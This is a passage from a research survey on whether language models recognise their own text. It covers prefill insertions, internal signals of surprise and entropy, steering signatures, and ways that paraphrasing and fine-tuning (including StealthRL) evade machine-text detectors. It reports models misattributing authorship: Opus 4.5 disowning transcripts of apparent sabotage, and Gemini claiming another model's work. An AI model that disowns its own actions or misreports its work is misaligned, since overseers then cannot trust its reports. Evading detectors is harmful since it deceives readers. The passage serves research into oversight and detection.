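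Style had a strong effect on detection. When other models rephrased the insertions, the odds that Opus 4.5 would flag them rose almost fivefold. When Opus 4.5 wrote the insertions while imitating five of its ordinary answers, the detection rates fell to 6%, 0% and 0%. Four of the eight models detected almost nothing under the standard conditions, but some of them could detect a large enough change in style. Gemma 3 27B flagged 1% of insertions in capital letters but 96% of those in a cutesy internet dialect.

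Wang and colleagues also measured how often models resisted an insertion by returning to their usual preference. Opus 4.5 resisted 49% of the time after inserted reasoning, often without flagging the insertion. Resistance depended mainly on which option the insertion favoured, and its correlation with detection across the models was close to zero (0.08). A return to the usual answer is therefore poor evidence that a model detected the insertion.

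The wording of the question also affected detection. Under the strongest prompting, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. For these insertions, letting it reason before answering helped most, and explaining how prefill works also helped. Asking only whether it had written every word, without mentioning prefill, led to lower detection than the standard question.

### When other clues give the answer away

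The 95% figure may partly reflect how Wang and colleagues made the insertions. In 97% of the cases where Opus 4.5 detected inserted reasoning, its explanation cited a structural oddity, mainly the visible reasoning tag, which the model rarely produces when answering casual questions.

Hidden formatting caused a similar problem in tests on longer transcripts. When Inspect, the software that ran the tests, reloaded saved conversations, it added tags to GPT-5.2's messages. The transcript viewer did not show these tags, but the model under test received them, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as evidence that it hadn't written the messages. On chat transcripts, the tags shifted its answers by 24 percentage points.

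On coding tasks, Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim work as their own when it had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a bug fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its own and wrote, "I remember the whole thinking process." By contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" almost every time, including for most of its own successful work.

Opus 4.6 nevertheless had the highest AUROC, 0.80, in another test, where 14 models judged the same conversations after Wang and colleagues had replaced some of the turns. The two results are compatible because AUROC, unlike a yes-or-no answer, doesn't depend on where the model sets its threshold. On the coding tasks, explaining prefill and its telltale signs to Opus 4.6 raised its balanced accuracy from 54% to 86%.

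Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of transcripts in which it appeared to have taken harmful actions, such as sabotaging research. This is the most worrying result for safety testing, but it is hard to interpret because Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the transcripts, and Opus 4.5 may have recognized that the style was not its own. Wang and colleagues had no real examples of this behavior from Opus 4.5, so they could not measure how often it would disown its own misconduct. When they repeated the preference test with ethical and safety questions, Opus 4.5 resisted 87% of the insertions in its reasoning, but its balanced accuracy at detecting them fell to 53%. It usually treated the inserted position as a leading question or as its own mistake.

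Models rarely comment on whether they wrote a text unless asked. When Wang and colleagues had models continue a conversation in which one turn had been replaced, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever remarked on the replacement. One reason may be that models treat any text in their own turns as theirs. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that 13 of 25 open models internally mark such text as their own, even if they didn't write it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model could still detect an insertion by checking whether the text matches what its earlier internal activity indicates it was about to write.

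## What a model's surprise at its own text explains

In experiments on the internals of open models, a model's surprise at a text affects how confidently it continues the text, but explains little of its answer when someone asks who wrote it. These results only partly support the idea that a model could recognize its own writing from low surprise alone. A language model tends to assign high probability to text it wrote, so asking whether it wrote a passage could in principle amount to running the log-likelihood test of 2019, with the model using its own score.

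### Perplexity and the answers of Llama 3

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, had the model summarize articles or continue passages from four collections, then judge its own texts and those of other authors. The prompt for each judgment included the original article or opening, the context in which the model's surprise is most informative.

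With all texts trimmed to the same length, Llama could still pick its own text over a human's, but it had little or no success telling it from other chat models' text. Ackerman and Panickssery showed the model one text at a time. It gave "yes" a higher probability after its own text than after the human one in 52% to 66% of cases, depending on the collection. The base model, which had no post-training, did so in about 50% of cases.

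Llama would have done better in most comparisons by relying on perplexity. Among the continuations, Llama's own text had lower perplexity than the human text in 99% of pairs. Yet the size of this difference had almost no correlation with its choices (−0.04), and the correlation did not exceed 0.16 in any comparison.

Ackerman and Panickssery then looked for something that did control the answers. They took 290 pairs in which Llama had judged both texts correctly and recorded its activations, the numbers the network computes at each layer for every token. They subtracted the average for human texts from the average for Llama's own to get a vector. Adding this vector to the activations around the middle of the network as Llama ran, a technique called steering, made Llama claim every text as its own, and subtracting it made Llama deny every text. Removing the vector's component from the activations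 lowered the share of texts Llama claimed from about 50% to under 30%, regardless of who had written the text. Adding the vector at its most effective layer did not change the answers to an unrelated yes-or-no task, so it doesn't simply make Llama more likely to answer yes.

The texts that activated the vector most were cheerful and conversational, while unpleasant or technical texts had the opposite effect. The vector therefore probably tracks the style that post-training encourages, which would explain why Llama had trouble telling its own text from that of other chat models. Steering shows that the vector can control the answer, but it is weaker evidence of how much the model normally relies on the vector. The correlation between how strongly a text activated the vector and the model's answer was only 0.11 to 0.15, no better than the best correlation for perplexity.

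*LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026) compares perplexity with activations as evidence of whether a model wrote a text. Four small models each wrote one- or two-sentence summaries of BBC articles. For each model, a simple linear classifier learned to separate the model's activations on its own summaries from its activations on the BBC's. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Model | Activations, with prompt | Perplexity, with prompt | Activations, no prompt | Perplexity, no prompt |
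|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.52 |

Perplexity distinguished Ministral's summaries from the BBC's almost perfectly when it was calculated with the prompt. Without the prompt it was useless, and the BBC's summaries were even more predictable to Ministral than its own, perhaps because some of them were in its training data. A classifier using Ministral's activations worked almost as well without the prompt. However, it was trained on labelled examples and only had to separate one model from BBC journalists, so it may have learned the general style of chatbots, or that of the BBC.

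### Lower entropy on a model's own text

A model can also react to its own text without reporting anything about it. Asvin G. and Lindsey had five chat models (27 to 72 billion parameters) answer the same 20 questions. Each model then read all the answers as if they were its own turns, and the researchers measured the average entropy of its next-token predictions. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. One model writing unusually predictable text can't explain this, because all five would then have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers.

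The gap in entropy between a model's own text and other models' text was near zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 nats for those with about 70 billion. The gap also depended on post-training. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B had nearly the same entropy on the chat version's answers as on other models' answers.

The base version of OLMo-3 32B, an open model with published versions from each stage of training, had no gap. After fine-tuning on example answers, the model had lower entropy on its own text, but only when the text was in the assistant's turn. Training on pairs of better and worse answers extended the effect to text in the user's turn and text without chat formatting. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers widened the gap further.

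The first two of these post-training stages can produce the gap even though neither trains the model on text it is currently generating. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that training on assistant turns makes the model more confident on those turns, which makes its own text less surprising and raises its confidence further. They do not claim to know the full mechanism. They compared only averages over 20 answers, so the gap may be too small to identify the author of a single answer.

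The effect also appears outside the assistant's usual voice. When all five models wrote and read in the role of a pirate or a scientist, each still had its lowest entropy on its own text.

### How surprise affects the next prediction

To see how a single token affects a model's confidence, Asvin G. and Lindsey took a fixed context, added one of several possible next tokens, and measured the entropy of the prediction after it. Let H be the entropy before the token, S the token's surprise and H′ the entropy afterwards. The results roughly fit a straight line:

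(H′ − H)/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + β

The left side is the relative change in entropy. On the right, S − H is the token's excess surprise, a measures how strongly the model reacts to it, and β is the change that follows a token exactly as surprising as expected. In the three-word example from the first section, H is 0.80 nats. If a were 0.2 and β were zero, word A would lower the next entropy by 11% and word C would raise it by 37%. (These values of a and β are invented.)

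The reaction a was similar for the chat model in a conversation, the chat model on web text and the base model on web text. The constant β was near zero on web text but strongly negative in conversation. When the model samples its own next token at temperature 1, excess surprise averages zero, so β is also the average relative change in entropy. In conversation, the model therefore became more certain even after a token that was as surprising as expected. The conversation measurements came from the start of an answer, so part of the difference from web text may reflect how answers begin.

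The formula also predicts how entropy changes at other temperatures. A low temperature favors unsurprising tokens, and each one slightly lowers the entropy of the next prediction. As expected, the base model's entropy fell as it generated text at low temperature, stayed about flat at temperature 1 and rose at high temperature. The lower entropy on a model's own answers could have a similar cause if other models' word choices have higher surprise under the model than its own do.

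This relation could still be a coincidence of the text, so Asvin G. and Lindsey intervened on the activations of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They sorted the activations by the surprise of the token the model had just read and averaged each group. Steering toward the average for surprising tokens raised the entropy of the model's predictions, and steering toward the average for unsurprising tokens lowered it. When they instead sorted activations by the entropy of the upcoming prediction, steering across a range of 0.93 nats moved the actual entropy by only 0.04 nats in conversation and 0.06 nats on web text. Llama's activations thus contain information about both quantities, but only the representation of surprise had much effect on its confidence.

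Surprise about a topic has a longer-lasting effect. When asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, the chat model usually chose the same one, while the base model's choices varied much more. Asvin G. and Lindsey then started the answer with "Haggis is", either after this open request or after a request to describe haggis. They took the opening from the model's own answer to the haggis request, so the style was the model's own. In all eight subjects they tried, the chat model had higher entropy over the rest of the answer when the opening followed the open request. The opening probably conflicted with the topic the model would have chosen. The base model showed the reverse, perhaps because it had no fixed choice and the opening narrowed the possibilities.

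### Reporting a prefill

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct could also report, when asked, that someone else had started its answer. To find out what these reports depend on, Asvin G. and Lindsey changed the model's stored record of the user's request. A language model saves intermediate results, called keys and values, for each token it reads and uses them to process later tokens. After Llama finished its answer, they replaced the keys and values for the request with those from a different request, without changing the answer.

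In one version of the test, Llama answered the open request freely, and the researchers then swapped in the stored values for the haggis request. Llama then reported a prefill that had never happened. This worked in all eight subjects, although in some of them the swap had to come at the right moment. In the other version, the answer did begin with inserted text, and the researchers swapped in the request that matched it. They tested this in the five subjects where Llama reliably detected short insertions. The probability of reporting a prefill fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth.

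Llama's verdict therefore depends on comparing the answer with what the model stored while reading the request. A swap made just before the model gave its verdict was enough to change the verdict, so the comparison happens at that point.

Asvin G. and Lindsey then split the swap's effect on the activations into a part along the directions that represent surprise and entropy and a part containing everything else. The first part alone did not change the verdict, while the second reproduced the swap's whole effect on it. The explicit report therefore does not use the representations of surprise that they had identified. They suggest that these separate pathways may explain why perplexity accounts well for a model's preference for its own text but poorly for its answers about authorship. The test covered only mismatches of topic, so a model may notice a foreign style in another way.

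The separation is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that a model's tendency to flag an insertion was a poor predictor of whether it would resist the insertion. Models also have a much simpler clue, which is whose turn the text is in. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* found that seven of 25 open models could distinguish their own messages from those of the user or the system. All seven were among the 13 that internally mark text in their own turns as theirs, an overlap that would occur by chance only 0.4% of the time.

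### Checking a word against an earlier intention

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey had already tested whether Claude models compare an output with an earlier intention. Lindsey asked the model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, forced the answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident.

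He then repeated the test, but added a vector for bread to the model's activations while it was reading the sentence, before the forced word appeared. He made the vector by recording the model's activations on a request to talk about bread and subtracting the average for other words. With the vector added, Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often, and it sometimes invented a reason for having said it.

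Two controls help rule out simpler explanations. A vector for a different word did not have the same effect, so disturbing the activations was not enough by itself. The vector for the forced word also had no such effect when Lindsey added it after that word, while the model was reading the question. The model's answer must therefore depend partly on activations from before the word appeared, not only on how well the word fits the visible text.

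Lindsey suggests that the model estimates how likely the word was, given its earlier predictions. This would still be a kind of surprise, but measured against a stored prediction instead of one recomputed from the text. Such a check could reject a sentence in the model's own style if the model had not been about to write it.

Other studies give mixed support. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept early in a conversation and stopped injecting it before they asked about it, so the only trace left was in the stored keys and values. After reading a document that explained how detecting injections might be possible, the open model identified them 39.9% of the time, with 0.8% false positives. Without the document, the injection had a negligible effect. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) also reports that open models can detect injected concepts,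 but that the results depend heavily on the wording of the prompt.

A version with pictures did not reproduce Lindsey's result. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) showed a model an image, forced it to name the wrong object, and asked whether it had intended that answer. Even when they had added the wrong object's vector beforehand, the model accepted the answer as intended in at most 1.3% of trials. The picture was still available to the model, so it may have checked the word against the picture and ignored any earlier intention. Lindsey describes the abilities he found as highly unreliable.

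### Personas and memorized text

A model has no earlier intention to consult when it is shown a text outside the conversation that produced it. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) tested this case by showing Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct short texts, mostly one-sentence news summaries, and asking whether it or someone else had written them. In its usual role as an assistant, the model gave the answer "Me" a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 on its own summaries, for sampling temperatures up to 1. The probability was near zero on human summaries and famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence.

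Llama rejected the famous texts even though it had memorized them and had very low entropy on them, so it doesn't simply claim whatever it can predict confidently. It also claimed its base model's summaries about as readily as its own, so its "yes" seems to mean that it could have written the text.

G. then used system prompts to put the model in 22 other roles, including librarian, pirate and dragon. Each persona wrote 30 summaries and judged those written by all the others. In one comparison, the default role, which G. calls the Assistant, claimed the librarian's summaries as its own with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with a probability of 0.05. Across the 22 personas, the Assistant claimed fewer texts the more its entropy on them exceeded the writer's (a correlation of −0.81).

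The same rule failed when a distinctive persona was the judge. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, but the dragon claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30. Comparing the judge's entropy with the writer's could not predict such cases, but comparing it with the Assistant's entropy on the same text worked better. A distinctive persona tended to claim text that it predicted more confidently than the Assistant did.

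G. interprets this as a rough likelihood-ratio test. If x is the text and e is the persona doing the judging, the model would be estimating

log qₑ(x) − log q_Assistant(x)

where q is the probability of the text under each persona. A high value means that the text fits the persona better than it fits the Assistant. The formula has the same form as the Neyman–Pearson test, with the Assistant in place of human writing. G. suggests that the Assistant plays this part because every role prompt is a departure from it, which makes it the one alternative that the model can always evaluate. When G. tried 22 other personas as the reference, the Assistant still ranked among the best three for seven of the eight most distinctive judges.

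The interpretation rests on correlations in one model, and G. calls it speculative. The calculations used average entropy, which is related to the likelihood ratio but not identical to it. When G. predicted the claims of a persona left out of the fitting, the predictions correlated with the actual claims at 0.47.

A larger gap is that the formula cannot explain the Assistant's own judgments, because its two terms are then the same. Dividing by a text's probability under human writing would explain why the Assistant rejects famous texts, since they are probable there too. But when G. used the base model, which learned mainly from human writing, as the reference for Assistant-like personas, it ranked only 11th to 19th. It is still unknown what the Assistant compares its own text with.

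G. also steered Llama along a direction associated with entropy. Steering toward low entropy at every token made Llama claim nearly all summaries, including human ones, and steering toward high entropy made it reject nearly all of them. Most of this effect came from the tokens before the summary. When G. steered only the summary, Llama never claimed the human texts and claimed fewer of its own. The intervention may therefore have changed how readily Llama answered "Me" more than how it read the text. The directions for entropy and surprise had no effect on the prefill reports, but this experiment shows that the result does not extend to every question about authorship.

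### Planting a signature by steering

None of these natural signals can separate two identical copies of a model, because both assign the same probabilities to every text. To tell copies apart, Ardoin and colleagues give each one a signature, a random vector that they add to the middle layer's activations every time the model writes a token. Since 99.7% of the vector's entries are zero, it changes only about 12 of 4,096 activations in Llama-3.1-8B. This slightly alters the model's word choices, but the researchers found no obvious signs of it in the text.

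They read the signature by running the finished text through an ordinary copy of the model and recording its activations. A small classifier, trained on texts from each steered copy, predicts the source at every token, and the most common prediction becomes the final answer. With two steered copies of Llama-3.1-8B, this method had an F1 score of 99% on both news articles and answers to questions. For Llama-3.2-1B, the scores were 84% and 85%. Accuracy declined as the number of copies grew.

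The method can work even without a trained classifier. When a model processes steered text, its activations point slightly in the direction of the vector used to write that text. Picking whichever of two vectors aligned better with the activations was right 85% of the time, so the signature persists when activations are converted to words and back.

The signature is a kind of watermark that depends on the activations, not on the model's surprise or its answers about authorship. The detector needs full access to the model, and recording the activations takes about a fifth as long as generating the text. Detection is no better than chance when the text comes from a different model family. The vector and the layer must stay secret, because anyone who knew them could forge the signature.

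## What paraphrasing and fine-tuning do to detection

Paraphrasing and fine-tuning can both mislead a detector that uses a model's probabilities to score text. A paraphrased text is no longer a sample from the source model. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, changes the source model, so a scoring model that used to match it no longer does. Either change can make machine text as improbable under the scoring model as human writing. A better-matched scoring model can partly correct for fine-tuning, but not for paraphrasing.

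### How each change moves excess surprise

In the three-word example from the first section, the model gives words A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and text sampled at temperature 0.5 has an average excess surprise of −0.32 nats per token. Suppose a paraphraser replaces a fifth of the words, choosing A, B and C equally often as replacements. The average rises to −0.13, and the Fast-DetectGPT score over 100 tokens falls from 4.5 to 1.8. If the paraphraser replaces a third of the words, the average and the score are both close to zero, as they tend to be for human text.

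The example leaves out the effect of context. The source model generated each word based on the exact words before it. When a paraphraser changes one word, the unchanged words after it can also become less probable under the model, because they now follow a different context.

The effect of paraphrasing also depends on the method. Words substituted from a thesaurus are usually less probable than the originals. A chat model's paraphrase uses words that are probable for chat models, so the surprise may hardly change. Such a paraphrase obscures which model wrote the first draft, but a model still wrote the final text.

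After fine-tuning, the text is still an exact sample, but from a different model. Let p be the original model, which does the scoring, and q the tuned model, which writes at temperature 1. At any position, the average excess surprise under p is

KL(q‖p) + H(q) − H(p)

where H is a model's entropy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra surprise that comes from using p's probabilities for words drawn from q. It is never negative, but the change in entropy can go either way. Tuning that makes word choices more varied raises the excess further, while tuning that makes the model more certain can push it below zero. If the tuned model in the example gives the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.09 nats and the entropy rises by 0.23, so the average excess under the original model is 0.32.

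Scoring with q instead brings the average back to zero, which removes the error the mismatch caused. The detector still works only if human text scores differently under q, and that difference may be small if the tuning taught the model to write like people.

### Early tests of paraphrasing

Mitchell and colleagues tested DetectGPT on machine-written news articles after using T5 to replace parts of the text. DetectGPT's AUROC stayed above 0.8 with nearly a quarter of the text replaced. The edits were local and weren't designed to mislead a detector.

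Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) reported a much larger effect in *Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text, but Retrieval Is an Effective Defense*. They built DIPPER, a model with 11 billion parameters that rewrites whole paragraphs. Paraphrasing with DIPPER reduced the share of machine texts that DetectGPT caught from 70.3% to 4.6%, at a false-positive rate of 1%. DIPPER became the standard test of whether a detector can withstand paraphrasing.

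### StealthRL: a paraphraser trained against detectors

A paraphraser can also be trained against detectors. In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) trained a small language model to rewrite machine text, rewarding it for low detector scores and, with less weight, for keeping the meaning. The detector scores came from Fast-DetectGPT and a classifier built on RoBERTa, a small language model. The training left out two other detectors, Binoculars and the classifier from the MAGE benchmark.

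The test used 14,656 machine texts and 15,310 human ones, with each detector's threshold set to flag 1% of the human texts. The table compares StealthRL with a paraphrase by a language model that had no feedback from detectors.

| Detector | Caught, original text | Caught, ordinary paraphrase | Caught, StealthRL | AUROC, original text | AUROC, StealthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 36.7% | 15.8% | 0.2% | 0.71 | 0.06 |
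| Fast-DetectGPT | 38.8% | 14.8% | 0.2% | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| RoBERTa classifier | 20.3% | 11.1% | 0.2% | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| MAGE classifier | 84.3% | 72.0% | 8.9% | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Average | 45.0% | 28.4% | 2.4% | 0.79 | 0.43 |

Three of the four detectors were weak before any paraphrasing. Binoculars ran on two small GPT-2 models instead of the Falcon pair, which may partly explain its low starting score. But the MAGE classifier fell from 84% to 9% after paraphrasing, even though the paraphraser was never trained against it.

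The AUROCs for Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT are close to zero, which means both detectors scored StealthRL's texts as more human than nearly all human writing. An AUROC of 0.5 would mean they could not tell the two apart. The rewritten texts had a perplexity of 149 under GPT-2, compared with 27 for the originals. The MAGE classifier still rated most of them as more likely to be AI-written than most human texts, but few scored above a threshold that flags only 1% of human texts.

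The rewriting also damaged the texts. Ranganath and Ramesh used a language model to estimate the probability that the original and the paraphrase each implied the other. This probability averaged 0.97 for ordinary paraphrases and 0.32 for StealthRL's. GPT-5 nano rated the writing quality of ordinary paraphrases at 3.8 out of 5 and StealthRL's at 2.5. Someone who needs the rewritten text to remain accurate would have to correct it, so the 2.4% average overstates how easily a careful writer could avoid detection.

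### Binoculars and combinations of detectors

Commercial rewriting services don't publish their methods, but researchers can test their output. Shportko and Verbitsky ran 201 machine-generated texts through a service that people use to evade detectors, and mixed the rewritten texts with 201 human-written ones. The table gives F1 scores before and after the rewriting.

| Detector | F1, original text | F1, after rewriting |
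|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| RoBERTa classifier | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Five simple text statistics | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Statistics and RoBERTa | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| All three | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The text statistics include lexical diversity and variation in sentence length. Shportko and Verbitsky conclude that accuracy trades off against resilience, because the combinations that included Binoculars scored highest on the original texts but fell the most after rewriting. But combining all three methods still gave the highest score after rewriting. Adding Binoculars to the other two raised F1 by 0.04 before rewriting and 0.02 after.

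However, none of the scores after rewriting is useful, because a detector that flags every text gets an F1 of 0.67 on a test with equal numbers of human and machine texts. The original scores also come from a larger collection, so the drops may partly reflect a different mix of texts.

Radvand and colleagues found Binoculars comparatively robust across several kinds of attack, which seems to contradict this result. They suggest that its second model cancels out the effect of some changes in subject and formatting. A service that targets word choice and sentence structure, however, changes the quantity Binoculars measures.

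### When rewriting makes text easier to detect

Paraphrasing sometimes has the opposite effect. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2025), several systems paraphrased Reddit comments written by three chat models. The table gives AUROCs for three detectors, Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars and StyleDetect. StyleDetect uses a network trained to recognize when two texts have the same human author, and compares the style of each comment with that of 100 examples from the original model.

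| Rewriting system | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| DIPPER | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| TinyStyler, a style-transfer model | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

DIPPER and TinyStyler made the comments less like the original model's writing, so StyleDetect's score fell. But they left their own statistical traces, and both probability tests improved. Paraphrasing with GPT-4o mini lowered the probability tests' scores but left the style intact.

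Creanga and Dinu (2026) also report in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* that rewriting can strengthen the signal. They had Mistral-7B-Instruct rewrite machine text over three rounds to sound more human, then tested the result with a RoBERTa classifier. The ratio of distinct verbs to all verbs in a text rose from 0.77 to 0.92, further from the human average of 0.57. The classifier still flagged 95% of the texts.

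Creanga and Dinu write that texts became easier to detect after a request to sound human, but their evidence has weaknesses. The classifier's average score fell from 0.9999 to 0.949. The rewritten texts also averaged only 18 verbs, compared with 50 in the originals and 62 in the human texts, and shorter texts repeat fewer verbs regardless of who writes them. At the same threshold, the classifier flagged 76% of human-written scientific abstracts, so it is a poor guide to authorship. The experiment does show that a request to sound human doesn't necessarily mislead a trained classifier, even if it changes most of the wording.

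### Altering human text as well

Most tests compare paraphrased machine text with untouched human text. But people also run their own writing through grammar checkers and paraphrasers, so a detector may respond to the paraphrasing rather than to who wrote the text. Shill and Nandi (2026) checked for this in *Attacking Only Half the Data* by applying the same 11 alterations to 720 machine texts and 1,440 human texts from the RAID benchmark. They set each of nine detectors to flag 1% of unaltered human texts.

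After DIPPER paraphrased the machine texts, the AUROC rose for five of the nine detectors. For Binoculars, it went from 0.85 to 0.93. Yet all nine caught fewer machine texts, and the share Binoculars caught fell from 74% to 68%. The AUROC can rise while the detection rate falls because the paraphraser made the machine texts' scores more uniform. Machine texts that had scored as human moved up, which improved the overall ranking, while some of the highest-scoring texts dropped below the threshold.

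The improvement disappeared when the human texts were paraphrased too. Binoculars then had an AUROC of 0.81 and flagged 14% of the paraphrased human texts instead of 1%, while Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20%. Across all the alterations and a second collection of texts, 31 of the 162 combinations of detector and alteration had significantly higher AUROCs when only the machine text was altered, and none did when the human text was altered too.

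Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms reduced the share of machine texts that Binoculars detected from 74% to 30%, while false positives on altered human text stayed close to zero. The synonyms made both human and machine text more surprising, but the machine text's score moved more than twice as far, probably because its original words had been more predictable. The AUROC of the study's two trained classifiers hardly changed.

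The most extreme false-positive rates came from invisible characters that split words into unusual tokens. The plain log-likelihood test flagged 98% of human text containing them. Stripping out these characters restored every detector to its normal performance, so this is a failure of preprocessing. Synonym substitution can't be reversed by similar cleaning, because the original word can't be identified from the text.

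These results are compatible with StealthRL's near-total evasion. StealthRL learned to make text surprising, whereas DIPPER was trained only to paraphrase and often substitutes words that are just as machine-like. DIPPER still works against older tests, and in Shill and Nandi's study it cut the share of texts caught by plain log-likelihood from 21% to 6%. The choice of measure also matters, since AUROC can rise while the share caught at a strict threshold falls. The source of the text can matter more than either the alteration or the measure. Binoculars had an AUROC of 1.00 on unaltered ChatGPT text and 0.43 on sampled text from MPT, an older open model, and no alteration caused a gap that large.

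### Models tuned against a detector

Fine-tuning changes how the model writes, so there is no need to paraphrase each text afterward. In *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2 7B write two continuations of the same opening, used a detector to pick the one that looked more human, and trained the model to prefer it. They repeated this with different detectors and limited how far the tuned model could drift from the original. Its perplexity on human web text rose from 8.7 to at most 9.7.

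The table gives each detector's AUROC before and after the model was trained against it. The last column gives the median AUROC of all six detectors on the same tuned model. The median was 0.80 without tuning.

| Detector used in training | AUROC before | AUROC after | Median of all six after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large classifier | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa-base classifier | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
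| Log-likelihood | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Log-rank | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| DetectGPT | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| NPR | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Log-likelihood was the easiest test to defeat, but training a model against it helped least against the other tests. The original Llama-2 assigned this model's text a lower likelihood than human text, yet DetectGPT still had an AUROC of 0.70 on it. By contrast, the model trained against DetectGPT also did well at evading most of the other tests.

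People noticed some loss of quality in text from a version of Llama-2 trained against Originality, a commercial detector. They preferred the original model's text 61% of the time. In a simulated classroom, Originality at first caught 89% of a small chat model's creative writing at a false-positive rate of 1%. After the chat model had one round of training, Originality caught 32%, and after a second round, 23%.

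For the four probability tests, Nicks and colleagues used the original Llama-2 as the scoring model. They call this an optimistic case for the detector, because in practice its user might not know which family of models to suspect. But the text came from a fine-tuned version of Llama-2, which the original no longer matched. They did not repeat the tests with the tuned model as the scorer, so the results don't separate the effect of this mismatch from a real move toward human writing.

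Later experiments suggest that much of the original model's style survives fine-tuning. Rivera Soto and colleagues tuned three open models in the same way against Fast-DetectGPT. The average AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT fell from 0.65 to 0.35, and that of Binoculars from 0.66 to 0.34. StyleDetect's fell only from 0.97 to 0.96, although it was still comparing the text with examples from the untuned models. Even training against StyleDetect itself lowered its AUROC by only 0.01. A control that used the same examples but compared meaning instead of style stayed between 0.64 and 0.67, so the examples alone do not explain StyleDetect's accuracy.

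They argue that "not machine-like" is a poor target for training because human writing has no single style. A model can move away from the features that one detector measures without writing like any particular person. *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (2026) describes a case that fits this argument. Training a model against one detector raised its rate of evading that detector from 1.5% to 98.5%, and the analysis found that the model did so by simplifying its language. The few texts that got past Creanga and Dinu's classifier were also simple and repetitive. One was a children's explanation of the food chain that used the same sentence pattern throughout.

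### Models tuned on human writing

Fine-tuning can defeat a detector even when the training doesn't involve one. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. For each of 30 of these authors, they also fine-tuned ChatGPT on the author's complete works. Writers with graduate training wrote competing passages.

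Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 97% of the passages that came from prompting alone and 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. GPTZero flagged 91% of the prompted passages and none of those from the fine-tuned models. Neither detector flagged any of the human-written passages.

Fine-tuning also reversed the preferences of readers with graduate training in writing. They had strongly preferred the human passages to the prompted ones, but they preferred the tuned models' passages to the human ones, with an estimated probability of 58% of choosing the tuned passage for quality and 74% for faithfulness to the author's style. Before tuning, these readers liked a passage less the more confidently Pangram identified it as machine-written, and this relationship largely disappeared afterwards. The tuning therefore removed features that expert readers disliked, such as clichés, as well as features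 that the detector used.

This differs from the models that Nicks and colleagues trained, which learned to avoid one detector's signal and lost some quality. Rivera Soto and colleagues say evasion requires a specific human style to imitate, and a model tuned on an author's books has one. But Pangram and GPTZero are commercial products, and the experiment did not include a probability test with the tuned model as the scorer.

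Fine-tuning a model on a new subject can also weaken detection. *PhantomHunter* (2025) reports that detectors became less accurate as Llama-2 7B trained on more scientific abstracts. After 11.3 million tokens, the accuracy of SeqXGPT, a trained detector that uses token probabilities from several models, had dropped by 41%.

### Does scoring with the tuned model help?

Using the fine-tuned model as the scorer usually gives the best result. *When Detection Fails* (2025), a study of social media posts, used seven models as scorers: GPT-2, two sizes of Llama, and two fine-tuned versions of each Llama. It tested each scorer on posts from each of the models that wrote them. For both log-likelihood and entropy, the AUROC was typically highest when the same model wrote and scored the text.

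The formula for excess surprise predicts this result, but even the best of the seven scorers may not restore the accuracy from before fine-tuning. The tuned model learned from human posts, so it should also give higher probabilities to other human posts. A scorer tuned on a novelist's books would have the same problem, because it would also give high probabilities to the novelist's own prose.

*DivScore* (2025) provides evidence of this problem, though it adapted the scoring model to specialized subjects, not the source model. Training the scorer on text from another language model raised the AUROC by 7.1% over no adaptation, and by 18.6% over training it on human text from the same field. Training on human text was thus worse than no adaptation, probably because it reduced the surprise of human text, which the detector uses as its signal.

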